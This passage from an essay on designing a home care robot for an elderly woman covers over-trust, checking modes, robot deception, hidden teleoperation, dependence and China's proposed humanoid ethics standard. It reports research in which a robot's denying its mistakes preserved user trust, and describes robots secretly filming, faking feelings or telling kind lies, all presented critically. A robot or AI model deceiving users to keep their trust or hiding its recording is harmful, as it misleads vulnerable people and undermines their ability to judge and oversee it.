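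Manor and colleagues see this as useful for designers, who could give a warehouse robot cheerful gestures so that workers keep trusting it despite occasional errors. In a home that would be a mistake, because the woman's doubts after an error are part of what protects her. *Overtrusting robots* adds that a human-like look invites a different kind of trust than a factory arm does. The example robot should therefore be polite but shouldn't celebrate or commiserate with her.

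### What reduces over-trust

The simplest countermeasure is to tell people the robot's limits, but it has a poor record. Manor and colleagues told every student, before both tasks, that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers had heard that their robot was broken. Ullrich and colleagues recall that early users of Tesla's driver assistance ignored warnings to keep their hands on the wheel. A name like "Autopilot" and salespeople driving hands-free had suggested that they didn't need to. Neither experiment properly compared people who heard a warning with people who didn't, so warnings may still help, but a company shouldn't rely on a sentence in the manual.

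Showing uncertainty is more promising in principle. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) lists confidence scores among the ways to dampen trust, though its experiment didn't test them. But even a signal that catches 90 percent of the mistakes can be slightly worse than checking every reminder. Out of 1,000 reminders, a robot that is right 98 percent of the time gets 20 wrong. Suppose it marks 100 reminders as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 mistakes. If she checks only those 100, she loses 100 units to the checks and 1,000 to the two mistakes she misses, for a total of 1,100. If she checked every reminder, she would lose 1,000.

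Asking for confirmation probably helps only if the user has to look at something other than the robot to answer, as with "Is the dispenser's light on?" but not "Are you sure?" Wang and colleagues' results give this some indirect support, since participants who could think of a way the robot might have gone wrong were less likely to follow it. None of these studies tested confirmation questions directly.

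An apology can win back some of the trust a robot loses by failing, without making the robot any better at its task. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, a four-legged robot fetched bricks for 30 people and counted stock. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This won back 44 percent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 percent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how people rated the robot's communication, and less was in how competent they thought it was.

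Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, show what restored trust can cost. Their 16 participants sent medicines around a simulated hospital 60 times, either letting a robot go alone or steering it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, earning 50 points for each success and losing 100 for each failure, while steering by hand always earned 30. Letting the robot go alone was therefore worth

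$$0.75 \times 50 - 0.25 \times 100 = 12.5$$

points on average, less than half as much as steering. The best strategy was never to rely on it. Yet by the researchers' estimate, people who trusted the robot sent it alone on every simple delivery and 91 percent of complex ones.

After each failure the robot gave one of four kinds of message. A long explanation was the best at rebuilding lost trust, with a 10 percent chance of moving someone from low trust to high, compared with 21 percent for a successful delivery. Denying the mistake best preserved existing trust. After a denial, 88 percent of trusting people kept their trust, compared with 67 percent after an apology and a promise. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials because they would be deceptive. But in this experiment even an honest message would have lost participants points if it restored their trust. A robot should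 explain a mistake so that its user knows what to do next, and let trust recover as its work improves.

Where a mistake could be serious, it is safer to design the robot so that over-trust does little damage. Wagner and colleagues surveyed parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with limited mobility. The children were under nine on average, and most parents expected them to run, jump or climb in the exoskeletons. In the example household, the robot's wide base and its rule of staying still around the child already limit the damage over-trust could do.

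### Trusting too little

Countermeasures can also go too far and cause under-trust, where people rely on the robot less than its reliability justifies. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of paper-mill operators in the 1980s who missed out on the benefits of automatic controllers because they didn't trust them. People also generalise from one failure to everything else a machine does. After the robot puts her cardigan through a hot wash, the woman may start ignoring its pill reminders, although the two tasks have little in common.

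Suppose that without any reminder she would forget one dose in 20, and that a missed dose is a loss of 100 units. If she ignored reminders, she would lose 5 units a day on average, compared with about 1 if she listened to the robot and checked the dispenser. Her best course is to keep doing both. The dispenser's own alarm reduces the loss in this house if she hears it.

### A checking mode for the pill reminders

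The example robot should switch to a checking mode after repeated errors, without relying on the woman to notice them, because she may have stopped looking. The dispenser records when its alarm sounds. Each evening a simple program, separate from the planner, compares that record with the times of the robot's reminders. After two mismatches within 100 days, the robot changes what it says to "I've given wrong reminders lately. Look at the dispenser's light before you take anything."

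The choice of 100 days is a compromise. The table shows how likely two or more mistakes are in a given period, with one reminder a day.

| Reminders that are right | Two or more mistakes in 30 days | In 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | over 99% |
| 98% | 12% | 60% |
| 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

A 30-day window would usually miss a robot that is right 98 percent of the time, which she ought to keep checking. The longer window catches 60 percent of such robots in any one period and rarely troubles the owner of a good one. Because it still misses the other 40 percent, she needs an easy way to check even when the mode is off. Putting the dispenser, with a large light, on the table beside her armchair would give her one. If this cut the effort of a check from 1 unit to 0.2, checking would be worthwhile until the robot was right 99.96 percent of the time.

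The robot should stay in checking mode until someone at the company has found the cause, however many correct reminders follow, because even a faulty robot that gets 98 percent of its reminders right has a better than even chance of a perfect month. It should give the message in its ordinary voice, without promising to do better.

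## Deception by the robot and its maker

When the example robot switches to its checking mode, it admits that its reminders have been wrong. But in the simulated hospital deliveries, denying a mistake preserved people's trust better than apologising for it, so a company that wants people to trust its robot has a motive to let the robot deceive them.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), calls a robot's signal deceptive if it breaks the expectations people attach to signals of that sort, and if this serves some further purpose of the robot or of somebody behind it. The signal can be a sentence, a look or a gesture. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception, and each could happen in the example household:

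- External state deception is about the outside world. The robot tells the woman that her daughter has just phoned, because this stops her asking.
- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks. When she comes home from hospital, the robot says it missed her.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability that the robot has. Its drawn eyes are closed, but its cameras are still sending pictures to the company.

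Danaher thinks lies about the outside world need no special ethics, because a robot shouldn't tell any lie that a human carer shouldn't. Hidden abilities are the most serious kind of deception. Friends and relatives owe each other more loyalty than a shop owes its customers, and a company that sells a robot as a companion or carer invites that closer relationship. A robot that jokes with the woman and secretly records her therefore betrays her in a way that a dishonest website doesn't. Danaher suggests always asking whose motives the robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the character who courted a woman in another man's name.

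A laundry robot may not count as a companion, and Danaher accepts that some robots, such as one that makes coffee in a café, never will. But a hidden camera in an old woman's bedroom would be wrong whether or not she was fond of the robot carrying it.

### Whether pretended feelings deceive anyone

Danaher's most disputed claim is that a robot that acts as if it cares usually isn't deceiving anyone. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so a wife judges her husband's love by what he says and does. Danaher argues the same evidence should count for a robot. If it shows affection in all the ways a friend would, and never acts against a person's interests, that person is entitled to treat the affection as real. This argument about evidence leaves open what, if anything, the robot feels.

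A husband's kindness takes some effort, whereas a company can add "I missed you" to 10,000 robots overnight because it helps sales. Words written to please a customer are poor evidence of a feeling. One affectionate sentence from a machine that otherwise carries towels would also fall well short of the full range of behaviour that Danaher asks for. Danaher would call such affection incomplete rather than false, which seems too lenient.

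In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2020) focus on the person who is deceived and argue that deception needs no intention. A moth's camouflage deceives birds without the moth planning it. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it, though the toymaker intended none of this. So if the woman believes the robot cares about her, she is deceived, even if its programmers only wanted it to be pleasant.

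The Sharkeys think deception is wrong when it harms people or society, whatever the motive, but they don't condemn every illusion. The woman might neglect her friends for the robot or confide things to it that she wouldn't tell the company. Her family might visit less because she already seems to have a companion.

Others think this counts too much as deception. Sorell and Draper, to whom the Sharkeys are responding, require that somebody intentionally creates the false belief, for instance that a robot seal is a real seal. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to a magic show, where the audience knows there is a trick and helps make the illusion work. On this view, a woman who wishes her robot good night is joining in a fiction. The Sharkeys accept that this can be true of people who understand robots, but think it less likely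 for small children and for older people with cognitive decline. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* suggests that trying to eliminate all deception may be pointless, since people humanise objects anyway, and focuses instead on the user's vulnerability.

### When knowledge comes and goes

Suppose the woman develops dementia. In the morning she knows that the robot, Porter, is a machine, and teases it. By evening she thinks it is a lodger and leaves it half her supper.

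The magic-show comparison works in the morning but not in the evening, because she no longer knows that there is a show. Even if she agreed to the game while she understood it, by evening she can't choose to leave as a theatregoer could. The problem with Sorell and Draper's definition is that it gives the company no reason to change anything. Nobody intended her to mistake the robot for a lodger, so by that definition nobody has deceived her.

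The Sharkeys' approach works at both times of day because they judge the belief by its effect on her. It may be making her eat less or lie awake worrying about the lodger. If it does her good, they would still call it deception but might not call it wrong, and they cite evidence that the robot seal Paro improves vulnerable people's wellbeing. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher they discuss, objects even to comforting illusions because he thinks people have a duty to see the world as it is, though it is harsh to impose that duty on someone who can't fulfil it.

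Many of the harms the Sharkeys list are predictions, which weakens their case. They acknowledge this for children, since nobody could ethically test what happens to a child whose only companions are robots. Still, their view implies that designers should make the robot behave in a way that wouldn't mislead someone who keeps forgetting what it is. For example, it shouldn't ask her how she slept or say that it was waiting for her.

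### Which deceptions people accept

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three short stories, one for each of Danaher's kinds of deception. The readers rated their approval from −100 to 100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100.

| Story | Approval | Deceptiveness | Thought someone else was also deceiving |
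|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a widow that her husband is alive | 22.7 | 62.4 | 21% |
| A shop robot says that lifting a heavy object hurts | −39.3 | 60.4 | 25% |
| A cleaning robot in a rented home secretly films the guests | −74.6 | 78.3 | 80% |

People found the kind lie and the faked pain about equally deceptive, but their approval differed by 62 points. They seem to have cared more about the purpose of the deception. Well over half of those who read about the widow offered a justification, usually that the lie prevented harm or spared her feelings. The faked pain made a worker send the robot away and give its share of the lifting to a colleague. More readers said that nothing could justify the secret filming than offered a justification, and most blamed the owner of the home.

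It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the kind of deception, because each kind appeared in only one story and the stories also differed in who benefited. Readers might have disliked the lie to the widow if it had sold her something, and forgiven the recording if it had caught a burglar. When Rosero and colleagues asked which behaviour people had been rating, only 60 to 72 percent clearly named the intended one. The readers' average age was 37, and they were approving a lie told to somebody else. The Conversation's *If robots could lie, would we be OK with it?* (2024) raises the question of who decides that a lie is justified, and notes that people trust a robot less once they catch it lying.

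The example robot's rules forbid kind lies. If it may say false things for the woman's good, the company has to decide what is good for her, and its assurance that nobody is watching her becomes harder to trust. When she asks where her late husband is, the robot should say "I can't answer that. Please ask your daughter." It shouldn't tell her that he has died, because she might grieve again every evening. Her daughter or a carer can choose between the truth and a comforting story. However, if nobody is there, she may fret for hours.

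### The person behind the robot

Teleoperation makes the Cyrano question literal, because a person is acting through the robot. If the people in the room don't know this, they are deceived both about the robot's skill and about whether somebody is watching them. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. According to SMARTmania, people were controlling part of this remotely, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage.

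1X, by contrast, sells the human help as a NEO feature called Expert Mode. In a session, as SMARTmania describes it, the owner picks a chore that NEO can't do, books a time and lets the operator in by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, puts on a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot while looking through its cameras. The rings of light in place of NEO's ears are a different colour while the operator is connected. 1X also uses the session to train its AI model, so NEO should need less help next time.

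The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height and can also hear what happens there, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X promises to blur people and to keep NEO out of rooms the owner marks as forbidden. But blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't clean it. In the example house, an operator would see the pill packets and whatever the bed linen revealed about the woman's health. At two minutes a garment, the pace in NEO's early press test, folding 20 garments a week would let a stranger look into her home for nearly 35 hours a year.

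BGR reports that defenders of these robots reply that people already let cleaners and electricians into their homes. The comparison is fair for a single session with an honest operator, but a cleaner doesn't usually film the house, and the woman can see where a cleaner is looking. A hacker could also take over the robot, even if the company chose its operators carefully.

### What NEO's buyers were told

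1X discloses Expert Mode, but its wording understates the human operator's role. 1X's product page, *NEO*, says the robot works "autonomously by default" and an Expert can "guide" it through unknown chores. The order page has the Expert "remotely supervise" the robot. Since a person steered NEO throughout its early press test, "drive" would have been more accurate than "guide". According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected NEO to do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X hadn't specified which functions would be fully autonomous.

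The legal documents covered even less. The first buyers to reserve a NEO paid a deposit and agreed to 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which included consenting to the company's privacy policy. The *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated a day earlier, covers website visits, contact details and payments. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or Expert sessions, which are the main risk to buyers' privacy. The terms of sale, which buyers see only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase, may fill the gap, and so may a newer notice.

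TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that 1X, in its published answers to common questions, promises not to sell owners' data or build profiles of them, and lets owners opt out of helping to improve NEO. The article also quotes Kathleen McGee, who warns that data is nearly impossible to withdraw once a company has trained a model on it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, in which NEO works better the more data its owner shares. An owner who shares little data may therefore pay the same $20,000 for a robot that works less well.

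People can consent on paper without knowing what they have agreed to. Rosero and colleagues recall that test versions of a Roomba vacuum photographed people at home, including children and someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures to train software, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people had consented to this in their user agreements.

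The robot's owner may not be the person on camera. If a daughter buys the robot for her mother, she could use her phone to give an operator access to it in the living room. According to SMARTmania, NEO's owners can also steer it with a headset from anywhere, so she could look around the house herself.

The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO openly as a body for remote workers. That would correct the false impression of what the robot can do and might be a good service, but a remote worker would then see into the home most of the time the robot was working.

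### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "I am a robot" | The belief that it is a person | Attachment to it, and ignorance of who is watching |
| A signal while a person is connected | The hidden operator | What happens to the pictures afterwards |
| No claims of feeling | "I missed you" | Feelings she reads into its eyes and voice |
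| A recording light | A camera that seems to be off | Who receives the pictures, and why |

The easiest remedy is a spoken reminder that the robot is only a machine. China has proposed making such reminders compulsory. The Sharkeys doubt that a reminder would prevent attachment, and think it might spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. The reminder is also misleading when a human operator is talking through the robot.

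A woman with weak eyesight may miss a light that changes colour, and a visitor won't know what the colour means. So the example robot should announce, "A person at the company is now controlling me and can see and hear this room." The same message should replace the face on its screen, in large letters. The operator should speak in their own voice and repeat the message to anyone who comes in. Only the woman can let an operator take control, and she must do it in the house at the time of the session. If she can't understand the request, her daughter has to be there too. Some sessions won't happen because of these rules, and chores such as folding towels won't get done.

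A light that comes on when pictures or sound leave the house is more useful than one that shows the cameras are on. The cameras run whenever the robot works, so the second light would be on for hours and she would stop noticing it. The robot's drawn eyes are less trustworthy than a light, since a hacker could draw them closed while the cameras were running. A small shutter over each lens would let her see for herself that the lens was covered. The microphones would still have to stay on so that the robot could hear her say "stop".

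None of these remedies shows that living with the robot won't harm her. The Sharkeys would make the maker prove that it won't, as with medicines, and would forbid robots in sensitive roles such as caring for old people until the maker has evidence that the robots benefit people. They also want limits on advertising, and mention a toy robot described as having "real emotions".

### "Do you love me?"

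If the woman asks this, "yes" would break rule 6, which forbids the robot to say or imply anything false. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher the Sharkeys cite, argues that a machine that says "I love you" always deceives, because it lacks the feeling, and that its makers can foresee the deception even if they don't intend it. The robot could reply "You're very kind" without lying, but she could take that for a yes. Danaher describes an account on which distracting someone with an irrelevant truth is a form of deception.

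The robot should answer, "I'm a robot, so I can't love anybody. I can do your washing." The Sharkeys would accept this as true, since they hold that present robots have no feelings. Danaher's theory also supports this answer, because a machine that carries towels and repeats an alarm gives her almost no evidence of love. The robot should give the grandchild the same answer.

The answer may hurt her, and if she has dementia it may hurt her again every time she asks. So the robot should keep it short, never bring the subject up and never argue if she doesn't believe it. If the answer keeps upsetting her, the family should take the robot away rather than have the company change the answer.

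## Dependence on the robot

Even if the example robot truthfully tells the woman that it can't love her, she may still come to need it. She could lose strength or a skill because the robot does the work that used to maintain it. She could grow so attached to the robot that she sees less of other people. Or she could arrange her life around a service that its maker later withdraws. These problems need separate remedies, because she can lose leg strength by relying on a robot she dislikes, and a robot that has only helped her can stop working when its maker goes bankrupt.

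### A test for harmful dependence

Being unable to manage without something is not a harm in itself. Someone who can't walk depends completely on a wheelchair, and that is no reason to take it away. The chair gets them to places they couldn't otherwise reach, leaves their remaining abilities intact, and keeps working without its maker's involvement. If it breaks, they can replace it with one from another manufacturer.

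A more useful test is whether the woman would be worse off if the robot disappeared for a month than if it had never come. If she would be, her dependence is harmful. The wheelchair user passes this test, because without the chair they are back where they started. Someone who could walk but used a wheelchair because it was easier may fail it, since their legs will have weakened.

The comparison has to allow for age. At 82 she would lose some strength in a year even without the robot, so comparing her with herself a year earlier would overstate the robot's effect.

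Affection also complicates the test. An owner whose dog has died is unhappier than someone who never had a dog, yet few owners regret having had one. For attachment, it makes more sense to look at her relationships with other people. If the friends who phoned before the robot came still phone after it has gone, the attachment has probably done little damage.

### Strength and skills

Muscles weaken quickly without use. In a 2008 study by Patrick Kortebein and colleagues, 11 healthy older adults stayed in bed for ten days and lost about 13 percent of their knee-straightening strength. Having a robot carry the towels is a far milder change, so the study shows only that inactivity can cause such a loss, and quickly.

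Even a small effect could matter in this house. On the figures used to choose the robot's job, the woman gets up about 20 times a day and falls about once a year, a tenth of the time while rising. If the robot saved her five rises a day by bringing things to her, it would prevent one fall in 40 years. An increase of just 3 percent in her overall risk of falling, caused by the lost exercise, would cancel that benefit. This estimate leaves out the other ways the robot prevents falls, such as clearing the floor, so she might still be safer with it overall, but having it fetch things she can fetch herself brings little benefit for the risk.

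She could also lose skills, such as sorting laundry or keeping track of what is in the cupboards. People rarely notice this kind of loss while they have help. When the robot goes away for repair, she may find she no longer knows which programme the washing machine needs for wool.

### Trials of companion robots

The case for companion robots rests mostly on Paro, the robot seal. In a 2013 trial by Hayley Robinson and colleagues, 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home either spent time with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or did other activities. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others. Residents also talked to the seal more than to the home's dog, and more of them joined in conversations about it. Paro gave the residents something to talk about with each other, which it can't do for a woman who lives alone.

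A larger Australian trial tested whether the robotics were needed. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) assigned 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes to Paro, to the same seal with its robotics switched off, or to usual care. Sessions lasted 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. On video, people looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. Paro also did somewhat better than usual care on pleasure and agitation, but no better than the switched-off seal, and a standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the groups. So a soft toy, which no company can switch off remotely, may provide much of the benefit at a small fraction of the price.

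The wheeled humanoid Pepper was also tested in a small randomised trial, published in 2021 as part of the CARESSES project. Thirty-three care-home residents in England and Japan completed the trial, and some of them had Pepper for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Their emotional wellbeing improved compared with residents who had no robot, but their loneliness fell only slightly, which could have been chance. Novelty could also explain the result, since two weeks is a short time.

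New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, to hundreds of older people. In 2023 it reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness among them. It gave no figures for similar people without the robot, and people who accept and keep a companion robot are likely to be those who enjoy it. The office also reported, as a success, that users interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day. They may have done so because it was good company or because they had few other people to talk to.

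### Heavy use of AI companions

Research on chatbots has larger samples, but its results are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with a person, and more than watching videos. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

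The second study can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The two findings are also compatible, since something can comfort a person for an evening and still take up evenings they might have spent with a friend.

Some of this probably applies to robots with bodies. Like a chatbot, a conversational robot is always available and never bored. A body may strengthen the effect. In a 2015 review of 33 experiments, Jamy Li found that people generally respond more to a robot in the room than to the same character on a screen. Unlike a phone, a robot stays at home, but this is little protection for someone who seldom goes out. The chatbot studies mostly involved much younger adults, so the size of any effect on a woman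 of 82 is unknown.

These findings are more relevant to UBTech's lifelike U1 than to a robot that carries washing, but the woman may talk to the example robot whether or not it answers.

### "Granny and the robots"

*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) makes the best-known case against leaving old people to robots. It raises six concerns: less human contact, loss of control, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception, and deciding when a frail person should control a robot. Old people get much of their human contact through chores, because the person who mops the floor also chats. If a robot does the mopping, the chat disappears, though nobody intended that. Since social contact is linked to better health, the Sharkeys think losing it may harm old people's health as well as making their days less pleasant.

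They still see a place for robots in care. A robot can give people something to talk about or connect them with distant relatives, and they think that with good guidelines it could make older people less dependent.

Defenders of companion robots reply that many old people get no visits for the robot to replace. For someone who sees nobody all week, talking to a machine may be better than silence, and it seems cruel to withhold it because a human visitor would be better still. This is a strong reply where nobody would come anyway, but whether anybody comes depends partly on the robot. A council that has bought robots may stop paying for visits, and after a few years it could correctly defend the robots on the grounds that people have no other company.

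In the example household, the reply is weak, because the daughter comes every week and the family could pay for help. NEO's monthly cost would pay for a cleaner instead, which would bring another person into the house. The woman may not want a cleaner, but somebody should offer her that choice.

### When the company closes

The clearest case of a maker ending support for its robot is Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. Embodied sold it for $799 as a companion that told jokes, played games and talked with children about their feelings. *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (Axios, 2024) reports that Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down after an investor pulled out, and that it could not offer refunds. All of Moxie's abilities depended on a constant connection to AI software on the company's servers. Some parents posted videos of themselves telling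 their children the news.

When Embodied closed, it expected its Moxie robots to stop working within days. Its *Closing FAQs* offered parents a letter, written as if from Moxie's fictional laboratory, to help explain the loss to their child. According to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees to keep the service going. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that some families had bought the robot in instalments and would probably have to keep paying. It quotes a Viennese psychologist who warns that any break in habit is a severe stress for autistic children, and that giving them a different robot won't help.

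Embodied then found a partial solution. Its *OpenMoxie Release* announced software that owners could run on their own equipment at home. They had to install a final update before the servers closed, on 30 January 2025 at the latest, and then set up the replacement without customer support or a warranty. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that the software came only after a backlash from owners, and that many missed the update. The article calls for end-of-life standards that would require makers to disclose from the start what stops working without their servers.

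Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), who studied Moxie's shutdown, point out that companies carefully design how people first bond with a social robot but give far less attention to how the bond ends. Moxie began with a series of "missions" to help the child and the robot get to know each other. There were no similar missions for saying goodbye, because the company had expected to stay in business.

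Losing the robot would be partly a practical problem for the woman. She might have cancelled her hired help, given away her long-handled grabber and let her daughter's laundry visits lapse. Replacing this help would take weeks, so getting only a few days' notice that the servers will close would do her more harm than losing the robot itself.

### China's proposed ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. It is one of nine planned standards, and the others cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) stresses that the ministry has published only a proposal to write the standard. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December,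 and drafting should take 18 months, according to El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides*. The text would then be finished around the middle of 2028.

The table lists the requirements that *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, Xinhua, 2026) gives for the standard, with a possible way to meet each one in the example household.

| Proposed requirement | In this house |
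|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while it is on | A permanent "Robot" label on its screen |
| Limits on excessive emotional companionship | Little to limit, since it doesn't make conversation |
| No inducing users to become emotionally dependent | It never asks her to stay and talk |
| One-touch control that turns off the emotional mode | It has no such mode, though she could switch off the drawn face |
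| The user actively confirms intimate physical contact | It never touches her on purpose |
| Informed consent to the use of data | She agrees, and the company tells regular visitors too |
| Automatic protection in private settings | Its lens shutters close at the bathroom door |
| Encrypted storage of biometric data | Applies to the voice data that tells her from the child |
| Deletion of data within set time limits | Pictures last a few days at most |
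| Irreversible destruction of data when the robot is scrapped | The company wipes the robot before recycling it |
| A unique identifier that nobody can alter | Investigators can trace the robot after an accident |

The standard would also cover algorithms and social fairness, and set duties for everyone from developers to recyclers. Reports differ on some details. Eastern Eye (2026) describes an announcement at every start and periodic reminders after that, while Xinhua's wording implies a continuous one. El Comercio mentions deletion at the user's request rather than within time limits.

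The ministry argues in the plan that distorted emotional bonds between people and robots threaten human dignity and physical and mental health, according to Geekweek's *Chiny zakazują miłości do robotów. Koniec wirtualnych romansów z maszynami* (2026). But it also sees value in robot company for older people, and wants basic safety and companionship functions to stay available without financial barriers.

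Two days earlier, on 30 November, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots in general. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that developers must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. If a robot is for emotional interaction or long-term company, they must assess the risk that users become attached and find it hard to break away, and give users a way to end the relationship. Robots for children, older people and people with disabilities need a separate risk assessment. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that developers must repeat the assessment after major updates. These guidelines are recommendations, while the planned standard would be compulsory.

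The ban on optimising for time of use or attachment guards against dependence that a company may cause without intending to. Suppose a company tests two versions of a robot's small talk on different customers and keeps whichever one people use for longer. After 20 rounds the robot may have become clingy, although no engineer ever wrote a clingy sentence. Taking time of use out of the goal removes this pressure, although some would remain if the company optimised for subscription renewals, because people attached to a robot are more likely to renew.

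### What these rules could miss or cost

The published summaries of the standard and the guidelines do not address lost strength. A robot that never says a warm word and does everything for the woman could comply fully with both while her legs get weaker. There is also no reported duty to keep a robot working, or to warn its owner, if the company closes. The standard's provisions on the end of a robot's life concern its data and who recycles it.

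The effect of the rules on attachment will depend on how "emotional mode" is defined. China faced the same problem of definition with its rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which an interaction would count as emotional if the AI met two of three criteria: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect what it says, and it has a structured empathetic style. The U1 would meet all three if UBTech's claims about it are true. A cheaper robot that told every customer "I missed you" each morning, without reading anybody's mood, would meet at most one and escape the rules, though a lonely person could still become attached to it.

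UBTech is also among the companies helping to draft the standard, along with Unitree and AgiBot. They know what is technically possible, but a company that sells silicone companions has a reason to want a high threshold for "excessive".

Constant identification could also become a nuisance. If the robot had to say aloud every half hour that it was a robot, it would make 20 announcements in a ten-hour day and give only one pill reminder. The woman would learn to ignore its voice, including when it said something important. A label on the screen would avoid this, but someone with poor eyesight or dementia may not read it.

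Confirming intimate contact is a sensible rule for a companion. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* quotes Nancy Dai, a researcher in Hong Kong, who singles out the rule because the problem never arose with chatbots. The rule would be harder to apply to a robot that provides care. If washing someone or helping them up counted as intimate, the robot might need a new confirmation for each touch, and it could not wait for an answer before steadying someone who was falling.

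A rule against dependence can deprive people of something they have grown attached to. Eastern Eye reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots after the July rules barred minors from virtual romances. The one-touch switch could have the same effect in one house if the daughter pressed it without asking her mother. A limit on "excessive" companionship may also cut off an isolated person's only conversation of the day. HeadTopics mentions speculation that Chinese policymakers worry about falling marriage and birth rates. If so, they may set the limit with young single people in mind, and it would have little to do with the welfare of an 82-year-old woman.

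### Limits for the example robot

Even so, the guidelines give the company the right starting point, which is never to set time of use as a target. The company still has to record the hours, because it can't calculate accident rates without them. But the people who write the robot's phrases shouldn't see those figures or earn bonuses based on them. The robot's constitution also needs an eleventh rule: "Never ask anyone to stay, talk longer or come back." A tester can check that more easily than a general duty not to encourage attachment.

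The woman should do a safe part of each task. Bending to the floor is risky for her, so the robot picks things up by itself. With the laundry, it carries the basket to the dining table, parks in the hall, and leaves her to fold. She then has to get up from her armchair and walk a few metres to the table, with furniture to hold on to. On a bad day she can tell the robot to put everything away unfolded. She decides how much she does, because it would be intolerable for a machine to withhold clean towels until she had exercised.

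With the pills, though, the robot should remind her as soon as the dispenser's alarm sounds, even if this does a little less for her memory. If it waited five minutes to give her a chance to respond on her own, she might take the pill at the alarm, then hear the reminder and take a second dose from the bottle in the cupboard.

To protect her contact with people, the robot asks once a day, at a time she has chosen, "Would you like to phone anyone?" This prompt is a fourth job, which the company has to add to the job scope. She picks the names that appear on the robot's screen, and if she says no, the robot must accept that under the rule about refusals. Nobody has tested whether such a prompt leads to more calls. It may irritate her, but she can turn it off. The family should agree not to use the robot as a reason to cut the weekly visit.

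The robot stays parked one day a week, ideally the day before the daughter's visit, so that the daughter can help with anything left undone. If the woman gradually manages less on those days, she may be losing skills or may just be ageing. To get a better idea, her daughter or a carer can stand beside her every three months and count how many times she can rise from a chair in 30 seconds. American health authorities consider fewer than nine below average for women of 80 to 84. A sharp drop is a reason to see a doctor and to have the robot do less.

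The last limit is a plan for withdrawal, written before the sale. The company can put aside enough money in a separate account to run its servers for six months, and promise customers that much notice. Refunds can't be the main part of the plan. If 10,000 customers had paid $20,000 each for robots expected to last five years, and the company closed after two, a fair refund would be $12,000 each, or $120 million in all, which a company closing for lack of money won't have.

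The robot also needs a preinstalled mode that works without the company, so that nobody depends on installing a final update in time. That mode should do very little. Moxie's owners could safely experiment with unsupported software because Moxie was a small talking toy, but a 60 kg machine with arms and cameras is a hazard without security updates. When the company's servers shut down, the robot should lock its arms and wheels and turn off its network connection. It can keep repeating the dispenser's alarm, which needs only a microphone and a simple program, until the family has it taken away.

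The family keeps everything else on the list. The grabber stays in the drawer, the dispenser works without the robot, and the daughter has the phone number of someone who does laundry. If the woman has dementia by then, the robot should do a little less each week of the notice period. The grandchild will want to know where the robot went, and her mother can tell her that the company took its machine back.

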